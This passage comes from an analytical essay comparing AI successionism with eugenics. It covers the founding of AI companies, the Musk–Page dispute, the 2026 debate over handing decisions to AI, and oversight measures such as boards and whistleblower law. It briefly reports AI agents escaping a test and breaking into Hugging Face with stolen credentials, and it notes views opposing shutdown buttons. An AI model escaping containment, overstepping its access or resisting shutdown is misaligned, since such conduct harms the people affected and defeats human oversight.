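The misquotation is a reason to check their other evidence, but it does not make the connections false. Torres also expects AI safety researchers who now want to slow down to join the race once they think alignment is solved. Häggström concedes that Torres has a point about how people behave, and sees some signs of this in the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They signed a warning about extinction and kept racing, which is far better evidence for Torres's prediction than anything Huxley wrote.

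The writer Ozy Brennan finds the acronym TESCREAL useful for explaining assumptions that people in Silicon Valley seldom state. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. But Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs in the acronym as holding all of them, although an effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, likewise finds that definitions of AGI embody incompatible values, so a single origin is unlikely to explain them all.

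Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper says that not everyone associated with the movements holds every view, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these movements. This answers part of Brennan's objection but makes the thesis harder to test, because asking AI researchers what they believe would no longer settle it. Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenists' racism and contempt for disabled people persist in these movements. Torres told Truthdig that an early article had catalogued some of the "more egregious and shocking instances". Such a list can show that the attitudes exist, but not whether they are more common among transhumanists than among other people.

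### How alike are the two ideologies?

The table compares typical versions of each view.

| | Eugenics | Successionism |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A better human population | A better form of intelligence than humanity |
| Ranking | Some people above others | Future machines or posthumans above people |
| View of evolution | Going wrong in modern societies | Leading naturally to machines |
| Who would decide | Scientists, officials and legislators | AI researchers and companies |
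| Who would lose | Mainly poor and disabled people and minorities | Potentially everyone |
| Means | Incentives, confinement and sterilisation | Building AI and letting it take over |
| Record | State programmes in several countries | Forecasts and proposals |
| Main factual claims | Mental traits are mostly inherited, and birth rates are lowering ability | Machines will surpass people and may be conscious |

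The clearest similarity is that eugenists and successionists both rank lives by quality and use the ranking to decide who should inherit the future. Galton wanted the "more suitable" strains to prevail, and Faggella wants a successor with richer experiences than ours. Both groups have to choose a standard, and they have tended to choose qualities they prize in themselves. Eugenists from the professional classes valued academic ability, and computer scientists value intelligence.

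Eugenicists and successionists also both claim to be on the side of evolution, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Fisher feared that civilised societies rewarded the infertile and bred out talent, so he wanted people to intervene. Sutton thinks the universe is already moving towards designed minds and advises people not to resist. Both men make a forecast and say what people should do about it, but either forecast could be right without creating that duty.

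In both cases, a few people would also decide for everyone else. British eugenicists needed a law for their sterilisation programme, so Parliament could stop them in 1931. Researchers who hope for a successor to humanity mainly need their employers to keep building more capable AI, and no legislature has voted on whether humanity should have a successor.

The greatest moral difference between eugenics and successionism is whom they would harm. Eugenicists asked other people to give up having children, and Fisher's family allowances would have paid most to professional families like his own. Successionists include themselves and their families among the people AI would replace. Torres cites Jaron Lanier's report that some people in AI consider having human babies "fundamentally unethical", but they apply this view to everybody. Successionism is therefore less discriminatory than eugenics,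 though it could harm far more people.

This difference is smaller for people who hope to transform themselves. If only the rich could afford to become posthuman, everyone else might end up as the inferior strain. *Whose Safety?* argues that promises to liberate all of humanity through AI do not really include Black and marginalised people.

Eugenics has harmed people, while the harm from successionism is so far hypothetical, so Sutton's lectures are not equivalent to sterilising a teenager. But human extinction, unlike a sterilisation law, could not be reversed. The evidence against eugenics also does little to settle successionists' factual claims. Penrose could test hereditarian claims by examining patients and their families, but no comparable examination can yet establish whether a machine is conscious.

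### Is it fair to call successionism digital eugenics?

Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean attempts to do away with biology, either by uploading human minds or by replacing people with separate AIs. Torres acknowledges that the old eugenicists wanted certain groups of humans to dominate others, whereas transhumanists want a new species to take over.

The comparison is most convincing when applied to people who want to redesign human beings. Galton called eugenics the science of improving stock, and choosing a child's genes or enhancing an adult's brain would be new ways of trying to do that. Torres told Truthdig that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of "liberal eugenics", a term that some philosophers who defend genetic enhancement use themselves. Liberal eugenics would leave the choice to individuals instead of the state, although Torres doubts that it would stay liberal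 in practice. Still, eugenics without coercion or control over other people's children lacks much of what made the original movement harmful.

"Eugenics" is a poor label for building independent machines, because doing so would not change anyone's inheritance or select which people had children. The label therefore fits Sutton, who is willing to let machines replace us, less well than it fits Peter Thiel, who told an interviewer that he would rather keep his body. Torres ranks the two men the other way round, because Thiel does not want to become digital. Torres also warns that focusing on AI successionists distracts from people who want to become posthuman themselves. That is a good reason to examine both groups, but calling them both eugenicists hides the difference between changing people and getting rid of them. Sutton's critics can object that nobody has consented to being replaced,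 and that objection does not depend on calling him a eugenicist.

### Is preferring humans like racism?

Successionists make their own historical comparison, to racism. According to Musk, Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Animal advocates use this word, modeled on "racist", for people who disregard an animal's interests because of its species.

Comparing a preference for humans over machines to racism and eugenics has some force against people who defend humanity only by appealing to ancestry, since eugenicists also wanted to protect their own stock. But racists make false claims about other people, whereas the differences between humans and computers are real, and nobody yet knows whether computers have interests that could be disregarded. The comparison therefore cannot show that machines deserve equal treatment without better evidence that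 they can feel.

Even if they can, a right to equal treatment would not include a right to replace people. The demand that a less intelligent group make way for a more intelligent one is much closer to the racists' own argument. Cave describes how Aristotle used differences in the ability to reason to justify slavery, and how European colonists used their supposed mental superiority to justify taking other people's land. Some Victorians excused the destruction of the Tasmanians by claiming that the Tasmanians had contributed nothing to knowledge or the arts.

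The colonists were wrong to think they were more intelligent than the Tasmanians, but the Tasmanians would have had every reason to object to conquest even if the colonists had been right. A successionist therefore can't defend replacing humans just by replying that the machines, unlike the colonists, really will be superior.

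## Do beliefs about the future steer AI companies and the public's trust in them?

Galton stated his beliefs in his will, so historians can trace his money to a university chair. Emails, sworn testimony and company filings leave little doubt that the founders of the leading AI companies expected AGI, and that several of them feared it would destroy humanity. These records contain much less about successionism.

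### Why the founders started their companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when few investors took the idea seriously. The next year Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The belief that AI would transform the world helped DeepMind find money as well as founders. Hassabis and Legg sought out Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who held that belief, and he became an early backer.

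Hassabis also alarmed Elon Musk. When they met in 2012, Musk said he wanted a colony on Mars in case a catastrophe struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligent AI could simply follow people there, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. At the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he tried to raise the money to buy it himself. He failed, and news of Google's purchase came out in January 2014. Musk's lawyers tell this story in the *Complaint* (2024) that began his lawsuit against OpenAI.

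OpenAI began with an email that Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he wrote that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory of seven to ten people that would create the first general AI, treat safety as "a first-class requirement" and give the technology to a foundation. Musk replied, "Agree on all." They registered OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

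These emails are better evidence of motive than anything the two men said in court a decade later, because they predate the company and its success. But Altman was also asking a rich man for help, and Musk's lawyers allege in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that Altman "feigned altruism" to get it. The timing is evidence against that allegation, because Altman had written in February 2015, before he approached Musk, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

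Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later told *Fortune* that the group had expected AI models to keep improving as developers used more computing power, and had thought the models would also need work on alignment. In a 2023 statement of its views, the company compared AI's likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and added, "we aren't confident it will go well". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extinction risks, led the first investment round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a large donor to effective altruism and later convicted of fraud, led the next round.

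Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, still expressed this fear in September 2026, when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Fear of AI thus created more companies that build it. Each group of founders thought AGI was coming anyway and that they would handle it more responsibly than whoever was ahead. In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says with regret that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow down. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that how each company began prevents it from stopping. That is too strong, because founding principles can change. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated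 that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", but within four years it had a for-profit arm.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Musk told the jury in April 2026, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." By his account, he had asked Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* has the fullest version of the exchange. If Musk is right, OpenAI was founded in reaction to a successionist remark that he rejected.

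Musk and his lawyers have given different dates for his conversation with Page. In court, Musk said it took place at a meeting in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). His lawyers had dated it to 2013 in the *Complaint*. They also described Page as the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which did not exist until 2015, so they were probably not working from a record made at the time. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the two men had argued at Musk's birthday party in July 2015.

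The date of the argument matters because Musk accepted Altman's proposal on 24 June 2015. An argument in July could have strengthened his resolve but not caused that decision. An argument in 2013 could have caused it, and would also help explain why he tried to keep DeepMind away from Google. Musk's lawyers say he often raised the subject with Page, so he may have merged several conversations into one.

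Accounts of what Page said also differ. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard him argue with Musk, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page regarded digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark confirms that Page called Musk a speciesist, but adds that Page thought things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Even in Musk's testimony, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, so he may not have accepted human extinction. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, since Musk had given his institute $10 million, but he published his account years before the lawsuit.

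OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and was acting out of "sour grapes". The jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict does not settle what Page had said ten years earlier, because the jurors did not have to decide that.

Whatever Page believed, it is hard to find evidence that it affected Google. The company had ordinary business reasons to buy DeepMind, which employed some of the best researchers in a technology that could improve its search engine and advertising. A chief executive with no views on cosmic evolution might also have bought it.

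### Looking for successionism inside the companies

Richard Sutton's career is the best place to look for successionism's influence on research. He helped lead DeepMind's office in Edmonton, Canada, from 2017 until the company closed it in 2023. His former student David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Few scientists have influenced the field more. But Sutton developed reinforcement learning in the 1980s, and its mathematics describes how to earn rewards, regardless of who sets them.

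Other researchers have used reinforcement learning for a purpose Sutton probably would not have chosen. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train AI on human preferences. People choose the result they prefer from each pair. One program learns to predict their choices, and another earns rewards for producing results that the first predicts people will like. Companies later used this technique to make chatbots helpful and keep them within limits. Penrose had similarly used Fisher's division of variance against eugenics.

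The evidence about hiring is anecdotal and consists mainly of remarks that Samuel and Lanier heard at meetings and parties. Nobody has published figures on how many employees hold such views or shown that a company prefers to hire people who do.

Critics make a stronger case about money. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, argues that billionaires are basing decisions about trillions of dollars on the hope of creating a successor to *Homo sapiens*. Her main example is SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. She writes that a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors depended on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close. This is good evidence that belief in AGI attracts money, but it doesn't show that investors want humanity replaced, because they were buying a share of future profits that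 would be of little use to them if humanity disappeared.

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, also raised $14.1 million in 2023 for his company Extropic to develop a new kind of computer chip. His ideas about the will of the universe may have brought him attention, but investors who believed in the chip could back the company without sharing those ideas.

The companies' published policies, however, support human control of AI. Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, a spokesperson said in Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models forbade them to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. The same year, Google DeepMind added to its safety framework the risk that a model might resist its operators' attempts to direct it or turn it off. Sutton, who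 dislikes the idea of a shutdown button for AI, would presumably oppose these policies.

Such policies are weaker evidence of what the people in charge believe. Customers want products that follow instructions, so a company run entirely by successionists might publish the same rules. The policies also describe developers' aims, which they may not achieve. Some leave room for change, such as Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which prioritizes human oversight during the current period of AI development. The company expects to allow its models more autonomy as its trust in them grows, but it considers giving AI irrevocable power a much larger step and wants to avoid it for now.

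Anthropic also studies whether its models might have interests that deserve moral consideration. Successionists share that concern, but so does anyone who thinks it would be wrong to make a machine suffer, and people can hold that view without wanting AI to take humanity's place.

### What profit and competition explain

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that advanced AI, with the computers it needed, would cost more than a nonprofit could raise, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk, who gave at least $38 million in all, wanted to run it and hold a majority of the shares. He left in 2018 after a struggle with Altman. The following year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and later added $10 billion. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). At the time of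 the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

Musk's own conduct supports Altman on this point. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the court he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and chose not to, but conceded under questioning that xAI is a for-profit. Each man accused the other of betraying humanity for money, but they ended up with the same kind of company, and the cost of the technology explains that better than either man's philosophy does.

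Rivalry between states has a similar effect. In a February 2026 interview with CBS, Amodei argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. People could reach that conclusion whether they feared AI, welcomed its rule, or had no opinion about superintelligence.

Companies whose leaders did not share these beliefs also developed the technology. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on machine translation, which did not require a theory of humanity's future. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who dismissed fears that AI would cause human extinction. Meta still built large language models, and in 2025 it set up a division to pursue superintelligence. Competition was apparently enough to lead it to the same goal.

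A company without the founders' belief in AGI would probably have moved more slowly at first. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money, but OpenAI was quicker to bet on making language models larger because its leaders thought this might lead to general intelligence. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a commercial race. After that, pressure from shareholders and competitors was enough reason for a company to join, even without a belief in AGI.

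Without the fear that AI could cause human extinction, OpenAI might not have begun as a nonprofit or hired people to work on alignment before it had anything to sell. This fear also helped produce ChatGPT, which accelerated the race between AI companies. Safety researchers helped develop training on human preferences, which made ChatGPT much more useful to the public.

It is much harder to name anything a company without successionists would have done differently. Without them, Google might have lacked Page's enthusiasm and OpenAI might have lacked Musk's money. But Musk had been worried since his conversation with Hassabis in 2012, and Altman wanted to get ahead of Google regardless of Page's views on humanity. Successionism may still have made some researchers more willing to do work they considered dangerous, as Kulveit suggests, but that would leave few traces in emails and accounts.

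### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about a related idea, handing decisions over to superintelligent AI. In a passage that Teslo quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander had described a version in which people, once satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Altman attacked such proposals early in the month. He said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer a cure for cancer if people would "lose all agency and control" in exchange. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though he, like Altman, did not name Anthropic.

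Three days later, Madison Mills of Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if this could be done safely. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. She also described an old company slide, which had come out in a lawsuit, with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told her that the expectation of a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety. He added that people don't always think it's good, but some do.

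People who favour handing control over to AI often use self-driving cars as their first example. They argue that once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. By the same reasoning, they say, it would be irrational to refuse to let AI make other decisions if it could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. But engineers can measure whether a car drives well only because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. People disagree about what a good government should do, so no statistic can show that an AI has answered that question correctly.

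Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He said such automation could save many lives, but companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from building more powerful AI without enough supervision. He compared governance by AI to autocracy, which he said people should reject even if it makes decisions more efficiently.

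Axios stood by its report. The headline used the phrase "surrendering human free will", but Mills wrote more carefully about giving up "some decision-making power". Her account relies on unnamed sources and does not establish how many employees hold the view.

With one exception, Amodei's earlier remarks fit fairly well with his distinction between governing and doing tasks. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" situations, which could describe a braking system or a hospital monitor. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". *The Straits Times* quotes this without its context, so it sounds like a prediction about politics. Mills quotes more of the passage, which shows that Amodei was talking about principal investigators, the scientists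 who run laboratories.

The exception comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought "makes sense to reward in humans". He offered this as a possibility and not a plan, and added that the systems' judgement could derive from human values, but deciding how to distribute resources is still a large part of governing.

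Both sides also had commercial interests. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Suleyman, who now runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. But Anthropic had gone public only a week before Amodei's reply, and its shares fell below their initial price that day, so he also had commercial reasons to reassure people.

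*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) suggests that the executives may disagree less in practice than they appear to. Altman also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", and had warned the UN Security Council in September about systems that make decisions people no longer understand. But all of them sell AI that does more and more on its own. Anthropic stated in its share sale filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei has said that this process may need limits, but has not said where they should be.

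The dispute is therefore good evidence that people inside leading companies think seriously about handing control to AI, but weak evidence of successionism. No executive said that humanity should give way to something better, and those who favour handing over control mostly want AI to look after people.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

The comment that came closest to successionism was Musk's. He had used the same image twice before he posted it on 5 October 2026:

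| Date | What Musk wrote about humanity's role |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though this was "increasingly probable" |
| April 2025 | It "increasingly appears" that humanity is such a bootloader |
| October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" |

Musk went from fearing that AI would replace humans to predicting it, and then to something like approval. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". According to Torres, Ball took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. Teslo, more cautiously, thinks that Musk, who became interested in AI in order to fight Page's successionism, now seems to have made peace with it.

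IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which Musk recast an old warning but kept his concerns about safety. His other statements give this reading some support. Less than six months earlier, he had testified that Page's indifference to human extinction was "insane". He described the purpose of Neuralink, his brain implant company, as "AI-human symbiosis". He has also long predicted that people will live alongside superintelligence "like pet Labradors", a humiliating future but not extinction. Arena Magazine also points out that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader, which stops running once its work is done.

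Musk's tone has changed since 2014, when he hoped that humanity was more than a bootloader. In 2026 he described a way for the bootloader to succeed. He has most likely come to accept a future led by machines, while still hoping that people will have some place in it. If so, he now agrees with much of what Page reportedly told him.

Musk's business decisions do not show the same change as his beliefs. He helped found OpenAI when he feared superintelligence, started xAI in 2023 while still warning about it, and kept building AI after he began to describe its spread as a success. Since he kept investing as his belief reversed, that belief probably does not drive his investments. But the October post is too recent for a firm conclusion, and he may still change what his companies do about safety.

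### Do leaders' beliefs affect public trust?

Mills reports that some AI executives are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions, because they think it is already doing damage and fear it will feed a growing backlash. Politicians have noticed this talk too. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said in November that God had given people dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

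The public was wary well before then. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts that summer and autumn. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts.

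The experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but they had only slightly more confidence in the companies developing it. Fifty-six per cent of the public were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25 per cent of experts. Fifty-nine per cent of the public and 55 per cent of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

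The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In autumn 2025 it asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Few people would object to a demand for proof of safety, and that figure includes people who would welcome superhuman AI once they had that proof. Even so, only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible.

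More recently, pollsters have asked about the buildings that house AI. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Castro cites, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 14 per cent said they would be comfortable with one nearby. Seventy-seven per cent worried that AI data centres would raise the cost of electricity. People can oppose a local data centre or worry about electricity costs without having heard of Page or Sutton.

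None of these polls shows that leaders' beliefs about humanity's future change what people think of AI companies. Pew's respondents may distrust the companies because of job losses, false information, earlier privacy scandals or a general dislike of big business. Concern about superhuman AI could come from executives' warnings or just as easily from films. Even a rise in distrust after November 2026 would be hard to attribute to the row over handover, which came during a year of hacking incidents and fights over data centres.

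The companies' planning suggests they worry more about accidents. In October, Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were privately preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, according to Herbst's account of the report. OpenAI said its exercises covered many scenarios and it regarded none as inevitable. The history of nuclear power gives them reason to worry. American support for new plants survived twenty years of waiting for electricity too cheap to meter, but fell after the accident at Three Mile Island.

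An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could divide people into four groups by random assignment, which Fisher introduced for field trials. One group would read an accurate account of an AI leader's successionist views, the second a report on electricity bills, the third a report on an accident, and the fourth something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same questions about trust. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers should also ask everyone beforehand whether they have heard of such views, because successionism can't explain existing distrust of AI companies among people who have never heard of it.

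## What can a field do about the beliefs of its leaders?

In November 2026, Dario Amodei explained his views on handing authority to AI because a journalist had reported on his employees, though nothing obliged him to. People who worry about what their field's leaders believe can act before a news story appears. They can fund ethics research, restrict what founders control, protect employees who object, let outsiders inspect the field's work and teach students its history. People have tried all of these measures, but usually to prevent harm from a technology and seldom to examine anyone's hopes for humanity.

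### Ethics research at the Human Genome Project

In 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He announced at once that part of the money for reading the human genome would go to a programme studying the ethical, legal and social implications of the work. He knew the history of eugenics well, and he also directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York, where Charles Davenport had run the Eugenics Record Office. The programme's main purpose was to foresee harms, especially discrimination by insurers and employers, before the science made them possible.

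NIH at first set aside about 3 per cent of its genome budget for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, and in 1993 Congress required at least 5 per cent. In 1996, 5 per cent was about $8.5 million of the roughly $169 million NIH spent on the project. Most of the money went to university researchers, whom the genome scientists could not dismiss for unwelcome findings. Google had more power over Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethics team. She lost her job in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her.

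A committee of the House of Representatives complained in 1992 that the genome programme had no way to turn research into policy. The programme had more influence on insurance. In 1995 its working group helped draft recommendations against genetic discrimination, and Congress put similar limits on group health plans the next year. In 2008 Congress generally barred health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but the ban did not cover life insurers. Patients' groups had also campaigned for these laws, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

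The clearest change within the science was in whose DNA the laboratories sequenced. Some early samples came from people whose colleagues might have identified them. In 1996 the project's funders asked for new, anonymous donors who had given proper consent, and laboratories recruited them. The consent form told volunteers to expect that no more than 10 per cent of the final sequence would come from any one person. In 2024 the magazine *Undark* reported that a single donor had supplied about 74 per cent. The programme had changed how scientists recruited donors, but it could not make them keep the consent form's promise once it became inconvenient.

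Nobody asked the programme to study the project's own leaders. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the working group, later recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would talk and get nothing done. In 2007 he told a newspaper that he was gloomy about Africa's prospects because tests suggested Africans were less intelligent, an opinion similar to Galton's. Cold Spring Harbor relieved Watson of his duties, and in 2019, after he stood by those views, it revoked his honorary titles. He had funded more research on the ethics of genetics than anyone before him, but it evidently did not change his mind.

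### Limits on founders' control

Galton's will kept Penrose from renaming the chair he held for eighteen years. Donors can avoid this by setting a time limit on spending their money. Julius Rosenwald, an American retailer who paid for thousands of schools for Black children in the South, required his fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died. A time limit doesn't restrain a founder who is still in charge, so a company also needs directors who can remove him.

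On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board ran a nonprofit and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave almost no details. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. They clearly had the power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff, and they had given the staff little reason to support them.

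OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, on terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the for-profit company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. But when the arrangement began, the two boards had mostly the same members, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

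Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, to elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change these rules without the trustees' agreement, and there is no known case of the trustees overruling the founders. Outsiders cannot tell how the Trust would fare in a crisis like OpenAI's.

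Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who fears being governed by Anthropic's models but owns no shares cannot sue on these grounds.

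OpenAI and Anthropic each promise in their stated purposes to benefit humanity, which is hard to reconcile with a leader's plan to let humanity die out. But a director could sincerely believe that people would be better off handing control to a benevolent AI, and the wording of the charter would not prove that director wrong.

### Protection for dissent

Employees often see a danger before directors do. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a serious break-in. Until 2024, departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised after the news site Vox reported this, and OpenAI dropped the condition.

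A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" involving a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

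These laws would do little for someone who objected to a company's purpose. An engineer who heard managers say that machines should inherit the world would have learned something important, but an opinion about the future is not in itself a specific danger or a breach of the law.

The dismissals at OpenAI followed a safety failure. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

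OpenAI said publicly that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not describe what the three researchers had done, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

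Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had not been the source of a leak to the press. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although he was the technical contact for its investigation. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They warned that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

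Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the rules and the messages. OpenAI had invited METR in and let it publish, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to hide the incident. But a company can welcome an investigation and still punish an employee for helping more freely than it liked. Both sides could be largely right if the researchers broke a written rule that nobody had been enforcing. California's law would probably not have helped Korbak, because it only protects disclosures to certain recipients, and METR, a private organisation, is not one of them.

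The dismissals became a political matter within days. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took them as proof that self-regulation is dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on new models until independent oversight existed. A letter from a minority of legislators cannot compel him. If the researchers are right, the lasting harm will be that their former colleagues withhold warnings, and it will be impossible to count how many.

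### Auditors and questions of purpose

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it again, and have independent directors oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

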